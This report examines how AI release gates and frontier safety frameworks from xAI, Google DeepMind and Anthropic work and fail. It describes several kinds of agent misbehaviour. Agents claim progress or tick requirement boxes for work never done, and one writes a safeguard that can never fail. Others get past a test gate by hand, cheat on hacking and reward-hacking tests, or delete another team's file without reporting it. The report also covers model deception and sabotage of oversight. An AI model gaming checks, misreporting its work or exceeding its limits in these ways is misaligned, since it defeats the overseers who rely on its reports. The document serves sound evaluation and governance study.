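| True rate | Pass | Manual review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% |
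| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% | 39% |

This almost eliminates automatic false blocks, but human reviewers now decide most of the difficult cases, including 61% of those where the agent's rate is double the limit. If the reviewers tend to approve whatever reaches them, the gate is much weaker than its 5% error rate suggests. The company could also set a rule for the reviewers in advance, such as requiring them to run another 500 tasks before they decide.

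All these figures hold only if the tasks are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose instead that the company runs 30 different tasks ten times each, and the agent always leaves the folder on certain kinds of task and never on others. If it leaves the folder on 2% of tasks, it has a 55% chance of a perfect record over the 300 runs, because repeating a task adds no information. With 300 different tasks, the chance would be 0.2%. Bhardwaj notes that runs can also be related if a provider reuses stored answers to identical requests or updates the model halfway through the test.

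The checker can also make mistakes. In the review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that a rule requiring every run to pass becomes more vulnerable to such mistakes as the number of runs grows. If the checker wrongly reports a violation in one clean task out of a thousand, a flawless agent will fail the 299-task test about 26% of the time.

### Retries and several gates

The 5% limit on false passes applies to one attempt. An agent at exactly 1% passes the 299-task test with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. If the company can make 14 attempts, each with fresh tasks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

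$$1 - (1 - 0.99^{299})^{14} \approx 0.51$$

This can happen without dishonesty when developers find a violation, adjust the agent's instructions and test again. Even if their adjustments do nothing, the agent has an even chance of passing by the fourteenth attempt. Jarmak recommends treating every modified agent as a new candidate that must repeat the whole test, which prevents a company from combining the best results of different versions but does not limit the number of attempts. If the company has registered that number in advance, it can divide the 5% between the attempts. With 14 attempts, each would need 561 clean tasks. Reusing the same tasks would be cheaper, but the developers might fit the agent to them.

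Adding gates has the opposite effect. If a release has to get through ten independent gates and each wrongly blocks 5% of good releases, the share of good releases that at least one gate stops is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The figure is lower if the gates tend to make the same mistakes. A company can also lower it by making each gate less sensitive. Bhardwaj's gate uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence of a decline in each scenario when there are many scenarios. This limits false blocks across the whole set but misses more real declines. Ten gates also don't necessarily protect ten times as well as one. If only one gate tests for a particular danger, the other nine offer no protection when that gate wrongly passes the agent.

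### What the record must contain

An auditor can check a release only if the company recorded what it tested, how it tested it and who made the decision. Jarmak gives a sample record that identifies the release and the exact system, the version of the task set, the number of repeats, the earlier release used for comparison, the individual results, and the rule for promotion, which the company writes down before the test. It has no field for a signature or an override, and an auditor would need both. For the folder gate, a full record might look like this:

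| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the software around it |
| Test | Versions of the tasks, the test environment and the checker |
| Rule | Threshold, number of tasks, permitted attempts, treatment of unclear results, and the date the company fixed them |
| Result | Every run and its logs, including crashed runs and earlier attempts, and the gate's verdict |
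| Signer | Who approved the release or reviewed an unclear result, and when |
| Override | Who departed from the verdict, and their reasons |

The crashed runs matter because a company could drop failures from its results by calling them technical faults. Jarmak advises that when the test environment breaks, the gate should hold the release but not count the run against the agent, and the company should report how often this happens.

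Programs can check much of this record with hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file is altered. The AGO gate stores a hashed copy of the test data and settings with every run, so Zeloni and colleagues can reconstruct a decision after both have changed. A hash of the model file can show that the company shipped the same file it tested. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that a hash cannot show how the file was produced, because repeating the training does not give an identical copy.

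Many companies that build agents have no model file, since they use a model on another company's servers. If the provider changes that model, the record may describe a system that no longer exists. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Jarmak suggests rerunning part of the test on the previous release. If the old release now fails too, something other than the new version has probably changed, and the company should hold the new release until it knows what.

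### When the checking goes wrong

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Park and Choi tested what happens when a gate relies on an agent's own account of its work. The agent repeatedly tried to improve a piece of work, and the gate decided whether to keep each change. They varied how the gate judged the changes but kept the agent and task the same. According to Jarmak's summary, when the agent judged its own work, it claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. The gate accepted every change, and the work fell 19% below the best level it had reached.

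A gate based on outside measurements gives the agent more accurate feedback, which could explain some of its advantage. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi therefore tried a version that revealed only whether the result had gone up or down. They report that this version still preserved most of the progress, which suggests that the gate itself made the difference, but they repeated the test only three times.

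Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, found a similar weakness in working software. IACDM is a method for developing programs with AI in eight phases, with a gate after each one. In early versions, the agent ticked a box for each requirement, and the gate checked that all the boxes were ticked. Moreira calls a gate that depends on the good faith of the agent it checks "an instruction wearing the appearance of a lock". One phase required a table of criticisms of the design. When Moreira looked back at old projects, the table was almost always missing, but the agents had ticked its box every time.

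Moreira replaced some of the boxes with stricter checks. For some requirements, the gate now checks that the document exists, although it can't assess the quality of the contents. For the requirement that all tests pass, a separate program watches the tests run and records the result. In an experiment with twelve projects, the program failed to record test runs in four, so the gate blocked work whose tests had all passed. Sometimes the program could not read the output, and sometimes it never started. It also stored "no result seen" in the same way as "tests failed". The AGO gate avoids this confusion by treating missing evidence separately.

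In all four projects, the agent got past the gate by manually feeding genuine test output to the recording program, and said so. The program would also have accepted invented output. The formal record for these projects correctly stated that the tests had passed but did not mention the workaround, so an auditor who read only that record would have concluded that the gate had worked in all twelve projects. Moreira learned of the workaround from the agents' written logs. False blocks can therefore weaken a gate in a way the arithmetic doesn't capture, because they give agents and developers a good reason to bypass it.

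Some checks cannot fail. In one of Moreira's projects, an agent wrote a safeguard whose condition could never be false, and 62 tests passed without revealing this. Mutation testing exposed the fault. In this method, developers deliberately break parts of a program to see whether its tests fail. Disabling the safeguard made only two tests fail, while a comparable change elsewhere made 14 fail.

*Numbat* (Tran and Dang, 2026) describes a machine-learning system for medical and other uses, whose medical components have 98 gates containing 1,944 individual checks. In the finished product, one component ran all sixteen of its gates but reported only fifteen, because the report used a separate, handwritten list that was missing an entry. The test of that report used the same list, so it expected fifteen and passed.

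Every check in the project passed. Tran and Dang discovered the error only when they installed the released product and queried it for the number of gates. They now generate both lists from a single source and finish every release by installing the product and repeating the query.

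## Thresholds written as test scores: xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind, which both develop frontier models, have included test scores in their safety frameworks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would deploy a model only if it scored below a set limit. Google DeepMind describes dangerous abilities in words and uses tests to detect when a model may be getting close to them.

### xAI's two limits

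xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February of that year and promised an updated version within three months. It took six. In the finished *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. The first was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of honesty. The second was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries", which are questions about biology and chemistry that xAI does not want its models to answer.

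A program could apply either condition by comparing two numbers. But xAI also allowed for an exception, writing that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. It did not specify who would decide this or what they would have to record.

The honesty limit came too late to affect Grok 4, the first model it covered. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the model as already on sale in July. The framework and Grok 4's safety report are both dated 20 August, and the report gives a dishonesty rate of 43%. When xAI set the limit at one half, it probably knew that Grok 4 would pass.

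### How MASK counts a lie

MASK has 1,000 questions and tests whether a model states what it believes when it has a reason to lie. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes three steps. Testers first put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. For example, it might have to answer a journalist on behalf of a company that wants to hide a fault. In a separate conversation without that pressure, they find out what the model believes about the same fact. Then they compare the two answers. An answer is a lie only if the model's belief is consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts it:

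$$\text{dishonesty rate} = \frac{\text{questions where the model contradicts a consistent belief}}{\text{all questions}}$$

This separates lying from ignorance, because a model that gives the same wrong answer both times has not lied. However, the dishonesty rate can be low for reasons other than honesty. Suppose a model has a consistent belief on 700 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts it on 430. Its dishonesty rate is 43%, but it lied on 61% of the questions where it had a consistent belief. If it learned to dodge 100 of those 430 questions, the rate would fall to 33% without the model telling the truth any more often.

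### Grok's scores against the limit

xAI reported later scores in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI being the name under which xAI now does business. One more score appears in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. It concerns Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming.

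| Model | Year | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2025 | MASK | 43% | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | 2025 | MASK | 49% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | 2025 | MASK | 46% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 2026 | None | Not measured | Below 50% |
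| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model scored well over the limit. The company's stated reason, quoted in the critique, was that it had built the model for coding agents and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That may be a sensible reason to give the score less weight, but the limit applied to "system deployment" and had no exemption for coding models, so the release was an override.

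Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval around 49% runs from about 46% to 52%, so the test could not establish that the model's underlying rate was below 50%. Under the three-way rule in Bhardwaj's release gate, the result would have been inconclusive and required human review. xAI's rule had no inconclusive range, and it did not specify the number of attempts, the instructions given to the model during the test, or the version of the test.

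The missing version mattered because xAI used three versions of MASK in a year. In April 2026 it scored Grok 4.20 on a "modified version" without saying what it had modified. It also offered a mode in which several copies of Grok work together, but did not score it because MASK replaces instructions that each copy needs. The framework had no rule for a missing score. The gate at the Italian consulting firm would have marked the case "not evaluable" and prevented an automatic pass.

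By the summer, SpaceXAI was using MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is reasonable, because xAI defines a lie as a knowingly false statement that the speaker intends others to believe, and role-play doesn't fit that definition. But SpaceXAI did not also publish a score under the old method, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the change in grading. The company also corrected the MASK result in the Grok 4.6 card five days after the card's original date.

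Outsiders could check even less about the limit on restricted questions. xAI built that test privately with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Grok 4 card gives no result for it. The closest figures, in the Grok 4.1 card, are for the filter that screens users' questions before the model answers. The filter missed 3% of the restricted biology questions and almost none of the chemistry ones. When testers added text designed to trick it, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so the whole system could have answered a smaller share. Grok 4.1's result depends on whether the limit of one in twenty applied only to plain questions or also to those with added text, which the framework did not specify.

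Comparing a score with a threshold is reliable only if the score is accurate. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the refusal scores in its earlier model cards covered only the English questions, although it had described the test as covering six languages.

### The limits disappear

When xAI (2025) revised the framework in December to comply with a new Californian law, it kept both limits word for word. xAI (2026) removed them in the version that took effect on 30 June, which the Grok 4.6 card cites. The new framework does not mention MASK or explain why the limits were removed. It still requires evaluations before public release and refers to thresholds, "risk tiers" and safety margins, but gives no values for them. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

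According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, eight days after the limits lapsed. The model's low score on the new test suggests that xAI did not drop the limit in order to release it. A 50% limit would also have been meaningless on a test where xAI's models now score below 2%. xAI could have set a stricter limit for the new test but chose not to set one at all.

### Why one half, and why MASK?

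xAI never explained why a model that lies on 49% of questions should be acceptable and one that lies on 51% should not. If the limit was meant to represent a safe level of honesty, one half seems much too high. It works better as a guard against getting worse, since it was a little above the current model's score. In that role it might have been useful, but then xAI should have lowered it as its models improved.

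The LessWrong critique also argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". xAI had placed the test under "loss of control", arguing that a tendency to deceive could make that outcome more likely. That link is plausible but weak. In MASK, the pressure to lie comes from the situation the testers describe, so a high score may mostly mean that the model goes along with whatever its instructions favour. A model that deceives its developer for its own reasons is more worrying, and it could still be honest in the journalist example.

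Another objection is that Grok 4 may have passed only because its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, told it to be honest. xAI reported that this instruction "sharply reduces" deception but did not publish the score without it. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post introducing the test, reports that telling models to be honest improved honesty by about 12%. If that means 12 percentage points, and xAI's prompt had a similar effect, Grok 4 would have scored about 55% without it and failed.

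Changing the prompt can move other safety scores much more. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and checked every run for cheating, such as looking up the published solution. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning and in 8.5% with the strictest warning, although four models cheated more. A gate with a 20% limit would therefore have blocked or passed the average model depending on one paragraph of instructions.

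Testing a product with the instructions it ships with is fair, as long as the claim covers only that product. But xAI measured Grok 4's 43% on the version it sells to software developers, who can write their own system prompts. xAI also thought Grok 4.20 might be more honest than Grok 4 because it followed instructions better, but this made it easier to misuse when the system prompt encouraged misuse. In xAI's tests of this, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

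The honesty limit had faults, but it was easy to check. MASK's questions are public, so anyone with access to a model could run the test and compare the result with xAI's published limit. The critics could point to Grok Code Fast 1 as a breach without arguing about what counts as acceptable risk. Under the present framework, xAI could release a model with the same score and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken a rule.

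### Honest answers and cheating agents

In December 2026, another Grok model ranked near the bottom on a test of reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system but does not do the job properly. The AI security startup Gray Swan runs this and other safety tests on other developers' models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 0.8% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 62.8% for the worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

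*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

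That agent would not have raised its MASK score, because it made no false statement. MASK compares what a model says with what it believes, while Gray Swan examines what an agent does. A model can be truthful in conversation but careless or devious when carrying out tasks, and it can also cheat and admit it.

SpaceXAI's own results show a milder version of this gap within a single model. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes an internal test of whether an agent claims to have done work that it never did. Grok 4.5 lied on 0.67% of the MASK-Rectified questions and scored 84% on this internal test, where a higher score means fewer invented claims. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that SpaceXAI tested scored 65% and 59%. On Gray Swan's test, newer models from those two companies took the top seven places, far ahead of Grok 4.7. The two tests cover different models and different behaviour,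 so their results don't contradict each other, but a company that chooses its own test can easily choose one on which it does well.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but outsiders cannot rerun it as they can MASK. If xAI had applied its old limit to Gray Swan's measure, Grok 4.7 would have failed by less than one percentage point. With so few scenarios, a slightly different selection could easily have changed that result.

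### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels. These describe abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions, and none of them contains a test score. A model reaches the cyber level, for instance, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Other levels cover harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

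Version 3.1, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels for risks that may appear earlier. One applies when a model could help people with few or moderate resources carry out weapons attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm". The other concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further precautions. Doubt is therefore enough to trigger this level, which is one way to settle in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. The critical levels instead describe something a model does or can do.

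A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. For the level concerning oversight, Google repeats the assessment periodically and includes risky uses inside the company. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case. At both tracked and critical levels, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the model's public release.

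That decision can depend on other companies. If a rival has already released a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for one company considering one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A model could then go from unacceptable to acceptable within a few months, even though its scores hadn't changed.

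### What happens when an alert goes off

Google runs "early warning evaluations," some of them automated, to find out how close a model is to a critical level. It sets an alert threshold slightly short of each critical level. Reaching an alert threshold starts a review but does not block a release. In the review, internal experts, and outside ones if needed, judge how close the model is to the critical level and what to do about it.

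Suppose a developer following this procedure has 100 hacking tasks and an alert threshold of 47 solved. A new model solves 55. The experts look at the failures and find that the model can carry out most steps of an attack but cannot join them into a complete one. They conclude that it has not reached the critical level, so the developer releases it, starts work on stronger safeguards, and tests the next version sooner. Another group of experts could conclude from the same results that the model has reached the level and needs a safety case before release, because a moderately skilled criminal could join the steps.

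A program can count the 55 solved tasks and raise the alert, but it can't determine which group is right. In Google's framework, even raising the alert may require human judgment, because the thresholds can draw on expert opinion as well as test results. Google also allows itself to move the threshold after an alert, which will sometimes be correct, for example if the tasks turn out to be easier than real attacks. But outsiders could judge such a change only if Google logged it, as researchers log amendments to a clinical trial. The framework publicly lists changes between versions, but a moved threshold would not appear there because the framework contains no alert scores.

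### How large must the margin be?

The alert has to come early enough that a model cannot pass from "no alert" to "dangerous" before anyone tests it again. If the dangerous level corresponds to a score of *L*, the alert threshold *A* should be no higher than

$$A = L - v(T + B) - e - u$$

Here *v* is how fast scores rise, *T* is the time between tests, and *B* is the time needed to build safeguards after an alert. *e* is how much a determined user could raise the score through better elicitation than the testers achieved, and *u* is the allowance for chance. With 100 tasks and a score near 50%, chance alone can lower a result by about 8 points one time in twenty.

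In the hacking example, suppose that *L* is 80, better elicitation would add 5 points, and scores rise by 4 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to build safeguards. The margin is then 4 × (3 + 2) + 5 + 8 = 33 points, so the alert threshold is 80 − 33 = 47. The table shows how the threshold changes if scores rise twice as fast.

| Points gained per month | Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Margin | Alert threshold |
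|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 33 | 47 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 37 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 59 |

An alert threshold of 27 would probably be triggered by models that nobody considers dangerous, and people would learn to ignore the alert. Monthly testing makes up for most of the loss, and having safeguards ready in advance more than makes up for the rest. A developer can get the same benefit by holding a model back until the safeguards exist, but this does not help if its own staff are already using the model for risky work.

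A gain of 8 points a month is plausible. The Grok family's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 54.0% to 65.9% in the five weeks between the launch of Grok 4.5 and the card for Grok 4.6.

Progress can also speed up without warning. In one of xAI's biology tests, models interpret figures from scientific papers. Grok 4 scored 29% in August 2025 and Grok 4.1 scored 34% in November. A developer extending that trend to April would have expected a gain of about 8 points. Grok 4.20 gained 32 points, which xAI attributed to training on images as well as text. The margin should therefore allow for the largest jump the developer considers plausible, and a planned change in training is a good reason to test again early.

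Google DeepMind recognises the general problem and says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. But the framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer or a fixed interval between tests. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and repeats the full assessment for later versions only if their abilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. An outsider therefore can't work out whether the buffer is large enough. Even Google would have difficulty, because the calculation needs a value for *L*, and no one knows which score on a set of hacking tasks corresponds to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

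One of the critical levels for AI research is even harder to anticipate with a test score, because a model reaches it only after it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google says it may use information about its own pace of research to judge how near this level is, so the warning would have to come from small increases in speed that the company notices in its own work.

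## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first company to adopt a frontier safety framework. Unlike Google DeepMind, it published a size for its safety buffer and a fixed interval between tests. It has since revised the framework eight times. In October 2024 it dropped the numerical buffer and the preset tests, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic recorded these changes in a public changelog and usually gave reasons, so outsiders can follow how the framework changed as the company used it.

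### Version 1.0: levels, tests and a buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic's example of a catastrophe was thousands of deaths directly caused by a model. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, including Claude 2, which might give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be useful. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained a model that needed ASL-3.

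Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the first set, mostly security, before it could train or store a model at that level, because someone might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It needed the second set before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. At ASL-3, for instance, the second set included a test that a model passed only if leading experts couldn't get seriously harmful help from it after trying for many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic.

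Anthropic set the pass mark for the autonomy threshold at a 50% aggregate success rate on a published list of tasks. It had not set one for the misuse threshold because it was still developing its biological tests with outside experts.

Anthropic also specified how much effort testers had to put into drawing out a dangerous ability. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could gain the ability through further work costing less than 1% of what its original training cost. This rule prevented a model from passing merely because Anthropic had trained it to refuse, since someone who stole the model could remove that training cheaply.

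To avoid overshooting a threshold, Anthropic set the tests to trigger early, with a buffer before the dangerous level that was meant to be a factor of six in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training.

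Suppose that the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and finds nothing, then tests again at 396. The remaining margin is

$$\frac{600}{396} \approx 1.5$$

In a later version of the policy, Anthropic used ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 takes

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 9} \approx 2.2 \text{ months}$$

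The company would have about two months to finish the tests while training continued, and that margin also had to cover any mistake about where the danger begins.

The policy specified what Anthropic would do if a test triggered. If the next level's security was ready, the company would switch it on and continue. If not, it would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company would write a new one and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

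A program could have checked the autonomy score, the test intervals and the cost of the extra training, but not whether a test was too cautious. That judgement determined whether a pause would last days or years.

The original escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic said in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

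### Version 2.0: an argument replaces the preset tests

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortcomings. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others it thought were better, without updating the policy. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer.

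Anthropic judged that all four problems posed minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters, but weak elicitation can produce a false pass, and without the buffer a fourfold gap between tests might be too long. An automated comparison of the test records with the policy would easily have caught the late tests and the replaced tasks, but it would have had more difficulty catching the two more important problems, the weak elicitation and the missing buffer.

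Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024 and removed several of the rules Anthropic had struggled to follow. According to the changelog, Anthropic replaced "prespecified evaluations" with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Testers instead had to match the effort of a likely attacker and informally estimate how much the model might improve. Anthropic kept the fourfold compute interval but doubled the time interval to six months because it had found that quarterly deadlines left too little time to improve the tests.

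Anthropic gave two reasons for abandoning preset tests. First, such tests might miss new risks or trigger well before any real danger. Second, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The second reason is weaker, because Anthropic could have recorded each new test and its pass mark shortly before running it, without asking the board, just as medical researchers register a new plan for each trial.

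The new version was stricter on paper about unclear results. Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. If the company could not make the case that a model was far enough from them, it had to add the safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous. However, Anthropic's own staff would decide whether the case was good enough.

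Reaching the autonomy threshold would also no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards automatically. It would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that abilities at that level justified those safeguards.

Anthropic also widened the escape clause. Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but would then have to press the US government to regulate. This made competition a possible reason to relax the rules sixteen months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although the clause was in a footnote and many readers still thought the promise was unconditional.

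### The first crossing

Anthropic revised the policy twice in the spring of 2025, shortly before it first needed the ASL-3 safeguards. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It also dropped the promise to define each level's tests before training models at the level below. Anthropic explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The notice on Anthropic's updates page mentioned only the new promise, so readers had to open the full policy to learn that the old one had been dropped.

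Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May and changed one footnote about security. The ASL-3 standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, so it no longer required protection against a skilled engineer who decided to steal the weights for personal reasons.

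That same month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Because of the timing, critics could accuse Anthropic of loosening a standard just before having to meet it.

Anthropic argued that the change fitted the dangers in question. The biological threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the main worry was that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

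These arguments are reasonable, although a single insider who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. But the arguments applied equally well a year earlier, so they do not explain why the change came in May 2025. The most informative account came later from Holden Karnofsky, who had written the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met this easier version.

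His account supports part of the charge. Under the stricter reading, which version 2.2 ruled out, Anthropic would probably have failed the standard or had to delay. But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which makes it comparable to a logged amendment in medicine. The log does not record whether the people who approved the change already knew that the next model would need ASL-3.

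The decision to activate the safeguards was more cautious. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of models helping novices make chemical and biological weapons was low. Anthropic had not shown that the risk was high, but version 2.0 did not require it to.

The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. Researchers developed the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to build them into the products, keep them cheap, handle complaints about harmless questions they blocked, and persuade partner companies to use them too. Having a public goal and an official responsible for it made these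 teams less likely to put the work off.

A gate can distort priorities even if nobody games it, and Karnofsky is less sure that Anthropic put its effort in the right places. The company concentrated on a few security measures, especially limits on outgoing data, which make a file as large as a model slow to copy out. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

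### When the tests stopped giving answers

After Anthropic activated ASL-3, it remained unclear whether the models were dangerous. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) writes that its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the high scores do not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

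Anthropic tried to close the gap with better evidence by supporting an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available, so any answer it gives applies only to older ones. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, more than nine months after the activation, that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

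The same problem arose with AI research. Under the policy then in force, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, similar to the one the policy required for models over the threshold. Because a report took little effort to write, Anthropic could publish one without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

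The gate still triggered safeguards when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic was in doubt about biological risks, so it added safeguards for them. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it a strong public case for regulation and for action by other companies, but "We can no longer rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for either.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

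Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 had described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own commitments included keeping safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. It moved the more demanding standards to the industry list. A developer whose model reaches the higher thresholds, for example, should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse it. Anthropic said it would try to advance these standards but could not commit to meeting them alone.

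| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides whether a model is near a threshold | Preset tests | A case made by staff | A case made by staff |
| If safeguards for the next level are not ready | Pause | Do not train or deploy | Explain why the benefits justify the risks; delay only in certain cases |
| Role of competitors | Ignored, except in an extreme emergency | May justify weaker safeguards | Part of the basic design |

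Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose much of its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind's allowance for rivals' models rests on similar reasoning and has the same weakness.

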